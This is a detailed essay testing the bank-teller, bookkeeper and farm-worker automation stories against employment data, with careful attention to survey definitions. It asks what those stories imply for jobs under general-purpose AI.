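# Do the classic stories about automation and jobs hold up in later data, and would they hold for general-purpose AI?

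## What are the reassurance stories, and what is each supposed to prove?

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software. The fear that it will leave people without work goes back at least to the Luddites, English textile artisans who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century. The fear was strong again in the United States around 1960, and in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission on the subject. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" (quoted in Autor 2015, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*).

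Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the fear that machines will cause mass unemployment, this time largely in office and professional work. People who think the fear is misplaced tend to reply with a reassurance story, a past case in which a machine took over much of what some group of workers did and mass unemployment did not follow. Three American stories come up repeatedly, about bank tellers, bookkeepers and farm workers.

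### The stories as people tell them

The teller story comes from *Toil and Technology* (2015) by James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. In his account, automated teller machines (ATMs) took over dispensing cash and accepting deposits, so each bank branch needed fewer tellers. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of teller jobs did not fall. Tellers spent less of their day handling cash and more selling financial services to customers they knew.

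The bookkeeping story begins with VisiCalc, a $99 spreadsheet program from the late 1970s that could redo in seconds calculations that took an accountant a day by hand. Spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, according to Goldstein (2015) in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a radio piece for NPR's Planet Money. But the number of accountants grew, because clients began asking what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less. The figures usually cited are 400,000 fewer clerks and 600,000 more accountants in the United States since 1980, which the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* also credits to Planet Money.

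The farm story is the oldest and the largest. Agriculture employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, by Autor's figures, mostly because of machinery and other technology. The people who would have farmed found work in factories and services. In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) claims only that the change has "not resulted in widespread unemployment".

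Bank of America's research team used all three stories in one report in April 2026 (Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*) and added that 60 percent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat tells a version of the farm story in which frozen food is the labour-saving invention. The teller story is the favourite. In 2026 alone, it appeared in arguments by the chief economist of the asset manager Vanguard (Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*), the former Trump adviser Stephen Moore (Moore (2026), in *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*) and a trade association of technology companies (CCIA's *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026)). US Vice President J. D. Vance has also told it in a speech about AI.

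People used to cite cash machines as evidence that automation cuts jobs. In 2011, President Barack Obama named them as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, contrasted his remark with Bessen's data. Schickling and CCIA both continue the story past where Bessen stopped, saying that teller jobs fell after about 2010, and both blame mobile banking.

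### Four different claims

"The jobs did not disappear" can mean at least four things:

1. The occupation survived. About as many people hold the job as before, or more.
2. Total employment survived. The old job may be gone, but the people who would have done it work at something else.
3. Wages rose.
4. The displaced workers did well. The particular people whose work the machine took over ended up no worse off.

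Bessen's teller story is about whether an occupation survives automation, while the farm story is about total employment and is close to a worst case for the occupation's survival. Someone who tells both is therefore making two separate arguments, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. The bookkeeper story falls between them, because one occupation shrank while a related one requiring more qualifications grew. The combined number of clerks and accountants rose, but that total doesn't show whether any clerks became accountants.

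The long record on total employment is good. Autor notes that the share of Americans in paid work rose over the twentieth century and that unemployment shows no long-run increase. The stories are less careful about wages. Vance, telling the teller story, added that tellers make more money than they did in the 1970s (The Washington Times, 2025). Moore writes that "studies" found tellers' pay rising but names none, and in the next sentence switches to the pay of bank employees in general. Bessen was much more careful. He conceded that the average worker's wages had stagnated, and he thought the real problem was this stagnation together with a shortage of people trained to use the new technology.

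Hardly anyone states the claim about displaced workers outright, but people tend to imply it when they make the other claims. Autor explicitly rejects it for tellers, writing that one who can count currency but cannot build relationships with customers "is unlikely to fare well at a modern bank". He also warns that the teller case "should not be taken as paradigmatic". Johnson's commission seems to have seen the same gap, since it was confident about work in general but also proposed a guaranteed minimum income and government jobs for the long-term unemployed.

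Weaving shows that an occupation can survive automation and eventually pay well even though its original workers suffer. Bessen writes that power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Late in the century, weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers. But Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* notes that automated weaving made hand-weavers' lives harder, as the Luddites had feared. Bessen also says that factory wages stagnated for decades before they rose, so the rise came too late for a hand-weaver who had lost his living at forty.

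Bessen calls workers "replaced" when machines eliminate jobs overall and "displaced" when other jobs exist that need new skills. Because both terms describe which jobs exist, they can obscure the separate question of who gets them.

### Why jobs might survive

All of the stories depend on the difference between a task and an occupation. A task is one unit of work, such as counting cash. An occupation is a job category in official statistics, and it bundles many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* uses radiology as an example. Reading a scan is a task, and software has become good at parts of it. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, tell people about it and sign the report. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and ten years later they are in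 short supply. A well-known 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of American employment in occupations at high risk of automation. Bessen objected that a computer that can do some of a job's tasks does not necessarily eliminate the job.

It does not protect the job either. For that the stories rely on three mechanisms.

One story is that cheaper output raises demand. By how much depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Suppose software cuts the labour in a tax return by 10 percent and the price also falls by 10 percent. If customers buy 20 percent more returns, the elasticity is 2 and total hours of work rise. If they buy only 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and hours fall. Hours stay the same when the elasticity is close to one. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok,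 chief economist at Apollo Global Management, expects the high-elasticity outcome for AI in professional work, a "Jevons employment effect". The term refers to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Demand for cloth must have been very responsive to price. With labour per yard down 98 percent, output has to grow fiftyfold just to keep total weaving hours level. But as farms became more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food, so demand for food did not grow enough to keep workers in farming. Those workers were helped by families spending the money they saved on other things. Autor's example of such a shift is the car, which ruined the trades that served horse travel and led to roadside motels and fast food.

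Automation can also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. This happens when tasks are complementary, meaning that they are poor substitutes for each other, so more of one raises the value of the others. For example, fast arithmetic can't replace knowing which question to ask about a business, but it makes a good question worth much more because somebody can answer it the same afternoon. The benefit goes to people who can do the remaining tasks. Autor contrasts a construction worker who can drive an excavator with one who is expert only with a shovel, whose wage will generally fall. Even the excavator driver may gain little if many others can learn to drive one.

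The last story is that new tasks appear. In one of Bessen's examples, desktop publishing led to fewer typographers and more graphic designers. Schickling lists cybersecurity analysts and payment-platform engineers among the jobs that came with mobile banking. Bank of America applies the same argument to the whole economy with its figure about jobs that did not exist in 1940.

Workers' share of national income, which economists call the labour share, can fall even if a country keeps all its jobs. For example, if automation doubles an economy's income from 100 to 200 and total pay rises from 60 to 90, workers earn 50 percent more, but their share falls from 60 to 45 percent. The rest goes to the owners of machines, software, land and firms. Lichtenberg cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that AI's gains will go to owners in this way unless AI also creates new labour-intensive tasks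 on a large scale.

### How to read an employment series

An employment series is a set of counts of the people in an occupation over time, all from one source and using one definition. Many of the numbers people cite do not meet that standard, and even those that do can mislead.

The choice of start and end year matters most. Autor's article has the number of American tellers rising from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, a gain of a tenth. In his talk of the same title, *Why are there still so many jobs?*, he starts with a quarter of a million in 1970 and says that the number has "roughly doubled". Together, his figures place nearly all of the doubling before 1980, but banks began installing cash machines rapidly only in the mid-1990s, so the later start year gives a fairer test of the machines' effect. The University of Michigan Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* also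 starts in 1970 and shows the count doubling, but it stops in 2010, just when mobile banking was taking hold.

A less obvious problem is that statistical agencies occasionally revise their lists of occupations. When a job title moves from one heading to another, the counts change although nobody has changed jobs. Researchers deal with this by recoding every year's data to a single list. One of Autor's charts sorts all workers from 1940 to 2010 by the occupation codes of 1950, and FlowingData's *Occupation Growth and Decline* (2019) uses similar unified codes to compare jobs since 1970. This makes the categories somewhat artificial, since a list from 1950 has no heading for software developers.

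Household and employer surveys also count workers differently. A household survey asks people what work they do. It includes the self-employed and normally counts each person once, by main job. An employer survey asks firms how many people they have in each occupation, so it usually misses the self-employed and counts someone with two employers twice. Comparing an earlier year from one kind of survey with a later year from the other can make an occupation seem to grow or shrink sharply when it didn't.

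The full label of a data series matters because it can narrow who is counted. FRED's *Employed full time*, a household-survey series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, shows 523,000 accountants and auditors in 2000, but it covers only men who work full time for a wage or salary. It leaves out women, part-timers and self-employed accountants, and a man who cuts his hours to part time drops out of the count even though he keeps his job. FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, which covers the offices of certified public accountants, includes self-employed and unpaid family workers. However, it counts workers by industry rather than occupation, so it includes a receptionist at an accounting firm but not an accountant at a car maker.

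The number of workers in an occupation can also rise while their share of employment falls. The number of bank tellers in Autor's example grew from 1980 to 2010, but their share of all workers shrank because the workforce grew faster. Bank of America's report cites as reassurance that the United States has 15 to 16 million retail workers, about as many as in the 1990s, but their share has shrunk because the workforce has grown. People usually tell the farm story in shares, which overstates the drop in the number of farm workers. If a workforce grows fivefold while farming's share falls from 41 to 2 percent, the number of farm workers drops by about three quarters, not the 95 percent that the share alone would suggest.

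None of these counts can show what happened to the displaced workers. The number of tellers would stay flat if every teller kept her job, but also if every teller lost it and was replaced by someone else. Researchers can tell these cases apart only with records that follow the same people from one job to the next. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, describes federal labour data as fragmented, often late and hard to link across sources.

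## What happened to bank tellers after the story became famous?

The number of bank tellers in the United States grew until about the 2008 financial crisis and has since fallen by more than 40 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 607,960 tellers. The agency's profile of the occupation, *Tellers*, gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. The decline was already under way when Bessen published his article in 2015.

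### Three counts of the same job

The long series that people quote, Bessen's chart of teller jobs from 1970 to 2010, joins figures from census records and from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers into one line. The two sources do not match exactly because the census counts people and the employer survey counts jobs. Writers also cite different long-run figures. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, both roughly 50,000 more than Autor's figures.

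Some recent charts use a household survey instead. FRED publishes the survey's teller series, which again covers only full-time employees, so its teller count is much lower.

The employer figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, the editions for May 2004, May 2007 and May 2011, and the agency's estimates for May 2020 and May 2023.

| Year | Long-run figures (census, later employer survey) | Employer survey, all teller jobs | Household survey, full-time employees only |
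|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 250,000 to 300,000 | | |
| 1980 | 500,000 | | |
| 2002 | | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | | 552,860 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 550,000 to 600,000 | 560,000* | 332,000 |
| 2011 | | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2020 | | 423,570 | 225,000 |
| 2023 | | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | | 339,200* | 183,000 |

*From BLS's employment projections, which build mainly on the employer survey.

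The gap between the last two columns mostly reflects working hours. In the 2012 edition of its profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that about 27 percent of tellers worked part time. Excluding them from the 2010 employer figure leaves about 409,000, which is still 77,000 more than the household count. Some of the remaining difference is probably tellers who describe themselves to interviewers as supervisors or customer service staff. The household sample also includes few tellers because the occupation is small. Its estimate of full-time tellers rose from 209,000 in 2017 to 240,000 in 2018, which looks more like sampling error than a real increase.

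The employer survey is the best of the three for the years since 2002, and the counts below come from it unless otherwise noted. It includes part-timers, and BLS has kept the same definition of a teller throughout. But each estimate pools about three years of responses, so turning points appear late and smoothed.

On this measure, banks added 81,000 tellers between 2002 and 2007, then lost 64,000 by May 2011 and another 121,000 by May 2020. The pace then doubled, and banks lost 83,000 more in three years. Since 2023 the count has hardly changed, while the household series has risen by 20,000.

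The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the decline to resume at about 4,500 jobs a year, but an earlier projection of its was far too high. In 2012 it projected 567,300 tellers for 2020, slightly more than in 2010, although the same page warned that online and mobile banking would reduce demand. The May 2020 count was about 144,000 below the projection. In its current profile, BLS also projects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who retire or move to other work. With that much turnover, a bank can shrink its teller staff without dismissing anyone, but we can't tell from the count whether banks did so.

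Tellers' share of employment has fallen even faster than their number. State figures in the May 2023 estimates imply that about 2.2 of every 1,000 American jobs were teller jobs, down from about 4.5 in 2007, when the survey covered roughly 135 million jobs. Earlier shares are rougher because they come from different sources, but tellers held about 5 of every 1,000 jobs in 1980 (500,000 tellers among some 99 million workers) and between 3 and 4 according to the 1970 estimates. Tellers are therefore a smaller part of the workforce now than when the ATM was new.

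Bank tellers are not paid well. Their median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Even a teller at the 90th percentile earned $49,680, less than the median for all occupations.

Median weekly pay for full-time tellers rose 18 percent between 2010 and 2019, from $487 to $575, according to FRED, while consumer prices rose about 17 percent. Tellers' real wages fell 3.4 percent between 2009 and 2014, according to *15 Minimum Wage for Bank Workers* (2015), a brief from NELP, which campaigns for higher minimum wages. Median pay then rose to $827 by 2025, well ahead of inflation, so most of the real gain came during and after the steepest job losses. Part of that gain may only reflect a change in who works as a teller, since the median rises if banks stop hiring beginners, even when nobody gets a raise.

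### Did new branches save the tellers?

Bessen's own figures are enough to test his explanation, because the number of tellers equals the number of branches times the number of tellers per branch. He writes that tellers per branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while urban branches increased by 43 percent. Multiplying the two changes (0.65 × 1.43) gives 0.93, so by his figures urban teller jobs fell by about 7 percent.

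Even if the 20 was 19.5 and the 13 was 13.5 before rounding, the product is still below 1, at 0.99. In remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen starts from 21 tellers, which lowers the product to 0.89. A small fall is compatible with the cautious sentence in his article, that teller jobs "did not disappear", but it contradicts his stronger claim in the quoted remarks that demand for branches grew enough to make up for the labour saved.

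The figure of 13 tellers per urban branch also seems too high. At that level, the country's 552,860 tellers in 2004 could have staffed only about 42,500 branches. The United States had roughly twice that many, most of them in metropolitan areas, so 13 cannot be the average for urban branches under the BLS definition of "teller". The figure may cover all branch staff, or only large city branches, but Bessen's article gives neither a source nor a definition. The proportional drop may still be about right, since an error that inflates both years by the same factor would cancel out.

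The national count still rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to 552,860 in 2004. Some of that growth may have come in the 1980s, before the period Bessen's figures cover, and some in small towns, which his figures exclude. BLS also counts tellers at credit unions, while his branch figure is for banks. The count rose by another 55,000 between 2004 and 2007, after his period ends.

The rise was probably not steady either. In *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, published in the BLS's journal, Morisi (1996) described an industry managing growing assets with fewer workers. She blamed bank failures and mergers and thought that ATMs may have contributed. *Where have all the tellers gone?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 1997) examined why banks with record earnings were trimming their payrolls. Both pieces are about bank employment generally, but a dip in teller numbers during the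 1990s followed by a recovery would fit them, and census figures ten years apart could easily miss it.

Roughly half of the 43 percent growth in urban bank branches between 1988 and 2004 only kept pace with population. The American population grew by about a fifth over that period, so branches per person rose by only about 19 percent. The share that kept pace was probably more than half, because metropolitan areas grew faster than the country as a whole.

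The remainder has at least two possible causes. Bessen argues that the ATM made a branch cheaper to run. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, supports this with costs per transaction of 27 cents for an ATM and $1.07 for a human teller. Another possible cause is deregulation. Conversable Economist points out that many states relaxed their limits on branching, both within and across state lines, during the 1980s and 1990s. Autor also mentions this, as does Bessen in remarks quoted by the Acton Institute, though not in his article.

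The two causes of the growth in branches are hard to separate because the law affected both. In 1980 Congress began to phase out the ceiling on interest paid to depositors, and according to Morisi the same act allowed ATMs to spread across state lines. Banks then had to compete for deposits, and they installed ATMs partly to attract customers and partly to cut costs. Oks adds that the law did not treat an ATM as a branch, so a bank could put one where it was not allowed to open a branch. In those places the ATM substituted for a branch, which is the opposite of Bessen's mechanism. Comparing states that had similar numbers of ATMs but deregulated at different times could help separate the two causes, but Bessen's article does not attempt this. ATMs contributed to the growth in branches, but nobody in this debate has measured how much.

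Without the new branches, the drop from 20 tellers per branch to 13 would have cut urban teller jobs by 35 percent. Branch growth offset most of the labour saved, whatever caused that growth, so this part of Bessen's account holds up.

He also argued that tellers survived because selling and personal relationships became more valuable once machines handled the cash. Neither tellers' pay nor their work shows much sign of this. The duties listed in the current BLS profile still begin and end with counting the cash drawer. Tellers "may" recommend a product, but they refer interested customers to someone else. The job requires a high school diploma and short on-the-job training. Some banks surely did turn tellers into salespeople, but with real pay flat through the 2010s, it's hard to see a general rise in the value of the remaining tasks.

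### Did the smartphone end the story?

David Oks, an essayist, argued in March 2026 that the usual teller story leaves out the effect of the smartphone. He accepts Bessen's account of the ATM. The machine took over most of a teller's tasks, but customers still went to branches, which needed staff for everything else. Oks argues that a customer who deposits cheques, checks her balance and pays people from an app has no reason to visit. The bank then has less reason to keep the branch, and if it closes, the tellers' remaining tasks disappear too.

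His general lesson for AI is that a machine added to a job designed around a person tends to leave bottlenecks that still need the person, even if it does most of the tasks. Large job losses come, he argues, when somebody redesigns the whole activity so that the job is no longer needed. Schickling's claim that AI is still in an "ATM phase" relies on a similar distinction.

Oks's evidence is that full-time tellers in the household series fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, and that the number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 percent since its peak in 2009. Bank of America alone closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Tellers and branches declined after the iPhone appeared in 2007, but these figures don't show that the phone was the reason.

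The best causal evidence comes from *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), published in the *Journal of Finance* in August. The researchers used the fact that third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first fast enough for practical banking on a phone, reached different counties at different times. Coverage rose from about 4 percent of the population in 2007 to 86 percent in 2018, with the biggest jump in 2011. For each county and year, the researchers measured the share of residents with coverage and tested whether branches disappeared faster where coverage grew faster. They compared counties only with others in the same state and year, which removes the effect of a national recession or a change in state law.

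In a manuscript of the paper, Jiang and colleagues estimate that going from no coverage to full coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4 percent. The effect was more than twice as large in counties with a high share of people under 55. This is consistent with the phone being responsible, because it was mainly younger customers who switched. Branch numbers did not fall unusually in the three years before coverage rose sharply.

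Phone companies do not choose counties at random, so the researchers also looked for something that slowed the networks but had no other connection with banking, and chose lightning. Frequent strikes damage equipment and make a network expensive to maintain, so places with more lightning got 3G later. In an earlier draft by Jiang and colleagues, the estimates from this method are larger than the simple ones and in the same direction. The two versions of the paper agree closely on the county result but differ a lot on how far an average bank cut its branches within a county, with 6.6 percent in the earlier draft and 1.3 percent in the later one, so the county figure is safer to use.

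The total number of bank branches fell by 9 percent over the period, and the researchers attribute only 15.6 percent of that fall to 3G. This share is slightly too high because it assumes that coverage went from zero to full. Coverage actually rose by 82 percentage points, which lowers the share to about 13 percent.

But the 13 percent figure doesn't capture the whole effect of mobile banking. If a bank launches an app and then closes branches all over the country, every county loses branches at once, and a comparison between counties can't detect the effect. Customers could also use banking apps over a home internet connection before 3G reached them. The study shows convincingly that mobile networks caused some branches to close, but it doesn't show how many closures mobile banking caused in total, and it doesn't measure the number of tellers.

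The number of tellers fell by 30 percent between May 2007 and May 2020. The May 2020 estimate is based mostly on responses from 2018 and 2019, so it is reasonable to compare it with the 9 percent fall in the number of branches by 2018. Together, the two declines imply that tellers per branch fell by about 23 percent, so most of the lost jobs were in branches that stayed open.

Branch closures have mattered more since then. Oks reports a 30 percent fall in branches per person since 2009, which works out to about 22 percent fewer branches after allowing for population growth. The number of tellers fell by 39 percent between 2010 and 2025. On these figures, branch closures and fewer tellers per branch each account for about half of the lost jobs.

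Thinner staffing partly fits Oks's account, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers. It also fits a much more ordinary explanation, that machines keep taking over tasks. BLS expects "enhanced ATMs" to issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks to let one teller serve customers at several branches. Oks says the ATM had reached saturation long before the decline. That may be true of the number of machines, but the range of tasks each one can do has kept growing.

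The timing is also a problem for his argument. He rules out the financial crisis because there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007. That is true of full-time tellers in the household survey, but in the employer survey the number had already fallen 8 percent by 2010 and 10 percent by May 2011, when hardly anyone banked mainly on a phone. Even in 2013, only 6 percent of people used mobile banking as their main way to access their accounts, according to the federal survey that Jiang and colleagues cite.

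In Oks's own series, most of the losses come in two periods. The number of full-time tellers fell by 67,000 between 2010 and 2013 and by 77,000 between 2019 and 2022. From 2013 to 2019, when mobile banking spread from 6 to 36 percent of people, it fell by only 24,000. The series is noisy, and the employer survey suggests a steadier decline through the 2010s, but neither shows teller numbers falling fastest when mobile banking was spreading fastest.

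Part of the answer is that many new mobile banking customers had already switched from the branch to a computer. In 2013, about 35 percent of people banked mainly online from a computer, and 30 percent relied mainly on a branch. By 2019, those shares had fallen to about 23 percent and 19 percent. Online banking would therefore be a more accurate explanation than the iPhone.

Other causes overlap with this one:

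- Mergers. A bank that buys a competitor usually closes branches that are close together, and Jiang and colleagues note that banks consolidated their branches after the financial crisis. However, banks were also merging during the 1980s and 1990s, when the number of branches was rising. Mergers explain who closed a branch and when better than they explain why the country wanted fewer.
- Interest rates. Branches gather deposits, and deposits are worth less to a bank when it can borrow elsewhere for almost nothing. The Federal Reserve held its rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015 and again from March 2020 to March 2022. Both of the steep falls in full-time tellers overlap with those periods, and the small recovery came after rates went up. This is a better match than the phone provides, but it rests on two episodes that were also a financial crisis and a pandemic.
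- The pandemic. Banks closed their lobbies in 2020 and customers who had avoided the app had to learn it. The number of full-time tellers dropped from 241,000 in 2019 to 173,000 in 2021.

None of these would normally shrink an occupation for good. The banks recovered from the crisis, interest rates rose and the lobbies reopened, but there were no more tellers in 2025 than in 2023 on the employer count. A lasting loss of customers at the counter explains this best, and the stronger effect of 3G in counties with younger populations supports this explanation. Oks is probably right about the main cause of the long decline, but he is too confident that the crisis and the ATM had no part in it. No study has yet established how many teller jobs digital banking removed.

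### Obama's claim and Vance's claim

In June 2011, Obama said that people use an ATM and "don't go to a bank teller". This is right if it means that a branch needs fewer tellers than before, and Bessen's figures support it. But the total number of tellers grew over the ATM era, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 544,150 in May 2011. Banks had lost a tenth of their tellers in the four years before Obama spoke, but ATMs are an unlikely reason for that drop, because they had been in the United States since 1969.

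Vance has made two different claims. In March, he said in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025) that more people work "in customer service in the financial sector" than when the ATM was created. That category includes call centres, among other jobs, so the number of tellers can't show whether he is right. Two months later, he spoke specifically about tellers in an interview that Douthat (2025) published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. In Oks's transcript, he says that there are "more bank tellers today" than when the ATM was created, and that they have "pretty good wages relative to other folks".

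Vance is wrong about wages, as the median teller earns 84 percent of what the median worker does. Whether he is right about the number of tellers depends on the starting year. Oks replies that there are "far fewer" tellers now, but his chart starts in 2000 and leaves out part-timers. Vance is narrowly right if the comparison starts in 1970, the year after the first American ATM, because the 339,200 tellers in 2025 exceed both estimates for that year. He is wrong if it starts in 1980, when ATMs were still fairly rare and there were about 160,000 more tellers than in 2025, or in 2007, when there were nearly 270,000 more.

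Starting the comparison in 1970, as Autor's talk does, credits the ATM with growth in teller jobs that came before ATMs were common. If the BLS projection for 2035 is right, whether there are still more tellers then than in 1970 will depend on which estimate for 1970 one accepts.

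## Did accountants gain what bookkeepers lost to the spreadsheet?

In the popular story, American accountants gained 600,000 jobs in the spreadsheet era while bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost 400,000, a net gain of 200,000. But for 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that clerks will lose 85,600 jobs and accountants will gain 79,400, a net loss of 6,200. The older figures are also much less reliable than their fame suggests.

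### Where the famous figures come from

Both numbers come from a 2015 Planet Money podcast. The summary in WVAS's *Episode 606* (2017) mentions only that the spreadsheet created some jobs and destroyed others, and Goldstein's radio version gives no job figures. The economist Tim Harford made the numbers famous. He applies them to the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch in a newspaper column quoted in Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, and he counts from 1980 in his BBC article. He credits Planet Money both times but doesn't say which survey the counts come from or how anyone made them comparable.

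The choice of survey could change the answer completely. Peirce College's *Accountants and Auditors* reproduces a BLS count of 1,332,700 accountants and a projected gain of 142,400. Going Concern, an accounting news site, dates that projection to 2014–24, which puts the BLS count in 2014. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*, which relies on census data, gives 1,927,085 for the same year. The difference of about 594,000 is roughly as large as the entire gain that people credit to the spreadsheet.

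For clerks the gap is reversed. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* reports 1.17 million in 2024, while BLS reports 1.53 million in 2025. This is probably because some people tell a census interviewer they are accountants when their employer would list them as bookkeeping clerks. If Planet Money used household data, part of the apparent move from clerks to accountants may be a change in what people call themselves.

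The government's household survey adopted a new list of occupations in 1983, and the heading for bookkeepers became "bookkeepers, accounting, and auditing clerks". Any comparison that starts in 1980 therefore has to account for the change. If the 1980 figure leaves out accounting clerks, the true fall was larger than 400,000.

Even if clerks lost 400,000 jobs and accountants gained 600,000, the two occupations together grew more slowly than the workforce. Adding the lost jobs to a recent count of 1.5 million clerks, and subtracting the gained jobs from the 1.33 million accountants in 2014, gives very roughly 2.6 million people in 1980. The net gain of 200,000 is about 8 percent over 35 years, while total American employment grew by about half.

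### The two occupations since 2000

The full-time figures below are household survey data, taken from FRED's series for clerks and its separate series for male and female accountants. The other columns come from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections, which also count part-time and self-employed workers. The 2021 figure for accountants is from the BLS's *Accountants and Auditors* (2022).

| Year | Clerks, full-time | Accountants, full-time | Clerks, all jobs | Accountants, all jobs | Total US jobs |
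|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,112,000 | 1,292,000 | | | |
| 2001 | 1,133,000 | 1,317,000 | | | |
| 2007 | 964,000 | 1,519,000 | | | 150.3 million |
| 2010 | 842,000 | 1,372,000 | | | 141.9 million |
| 2014 | 830,000 | 1,436,000 | | 1,332,700 | 150.4 million |
| 2019 | 657,000 | 1,683,000 | | | 162.8 million |
| 2021 | 741,000 | 1,373,000 | | 1,449,800 | 158.3 million |
| 2025 | 890,000 | 1,454,000 | 1,532,400 | 1,595,200 | 170.3 million |
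| 2035 (projected) | | | 1,446,800 | 1,674,600 | 176.2 million |

The number of full-time clerks was highest in 2001, but the series starts only in 2000, so it may have peaked earlier. From 2001 to 2019 the number of full-time clerks fell 42 percent, while the number of full-time accountants rose 28 percent. The popular story therefore looks broadly right until 2019.

Both trends then reversed. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of full-time accountants in the household survey fell by 229,000 and the number of full-time clerks rose by 233,000, leaving the combined total almost unchanged at 2.34 million. It's hard to believe that so many accountants became bookkeepers. The survey switched to another new list of occupations in 2020, which may have moved some people from one category to the other, and firms that could not find accountants may have hired clerks instead. Sampling error will also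 account for some of the change.

Accountant employment rose 20 percent between 2014 and 2025 on the BLS count of all jobs, while total employment rose 13 percent. But in Data USA's figures, the number of accountants fell 11 percent between 2014 and 2024. I put more weight on BLS because employers classify jobs by their duties. However, the 20 percent compares figures from separate rounds of projections, so some of the rise may come from changes in method.

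Much of the talk of an accountant shortage is based on the household figures. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier, and notes that fewer people are taking the licensing exam than at any time since 2006. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter find that accounting majors' share of business graduates has been shrinking since about 2015.

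Accountants' median pay rose 8 percent, from $77,250 in 2021 to $83,680 in 2025, while consumer prices rose nearly 20 percent. A shortage of accountants alone should have raised their real pay, so weak demand would better explain the fall. UCLA Anderson Review raises the possibility that time-saving software caused the shortage. One way it could have done so is by lowering real pay, which would discourage students from becoming accountants.

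### What did the spreadsheet cause?

The argument that the spreadsheet created jobs is that it lowered the price of testing different assumptions. On paper, the totals from several sheets fed into a larger one, so changing a single assumption was slow and few clients would pay for it often. With VisiCalc, they could ask "what if" repeatedly.

For accountants to stay as busy after the spreadsheet, clients had to ask many more questions, and each question had to involve some work that the software didn't do. Suppose a client used to ask two questions a year, and each took eight hours of arithmetic and one hour of choosing assumptions and explaining the result, for 18 hours in total. If the arithmetic now takes a minute, the client would have to ask about 18 questions a year to fill the same hours, and the accountant would spend nearly all of that time on assumptions and explanations.

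Goldstein's evidence for the rise in demand is the experience of one accountant, Allen Sneider, VisiCalc's first registered owner. His experience makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how large its effect was. Goldstein also describes doctors, a casino and a school principal using spreadsheets themselves, so much of the new analysis never reached an accountant. Some of it probably created jobs in other occupations. BLS counts 377,200 financial and investment analysts and 879,700 financial managers, and expects both groups to grow faster than accountants.

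The number of accountants was also growing well before VisiCalc. The census counted just under half a million in 1960 and about 700,000 in 1970, a rise of nearly 50 percent. Adding 600,000 between 1980 and 2015 would be much slower growth, at most 19 percent a decade even if the number had not grown in the 1970s. The spreadsheet may have kept growth from slowing further, but there is no sign that it sped growth up. The profession also did not change immediately in 1980. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants could throw away their paper columns only when Lotus 1-2-3 arrived a few years after VisiCalc.

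Other causes could easily account for much of the growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* attributes demand to globalization, a growing economy, and complex tax and regulatory rules. Certified accountants must sign documents that public companies file with the securities regulator, however easy the arithmetic becomes. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, added audits of companies' internal controls. The number of full-time accountants rose by 10 percent between 2004 and 2007, compared with 4 percent for all jobs, which is consistent with the law having raised demand. But the number then fell by 10 percent in the recession, so the business boom probably contributed as well.

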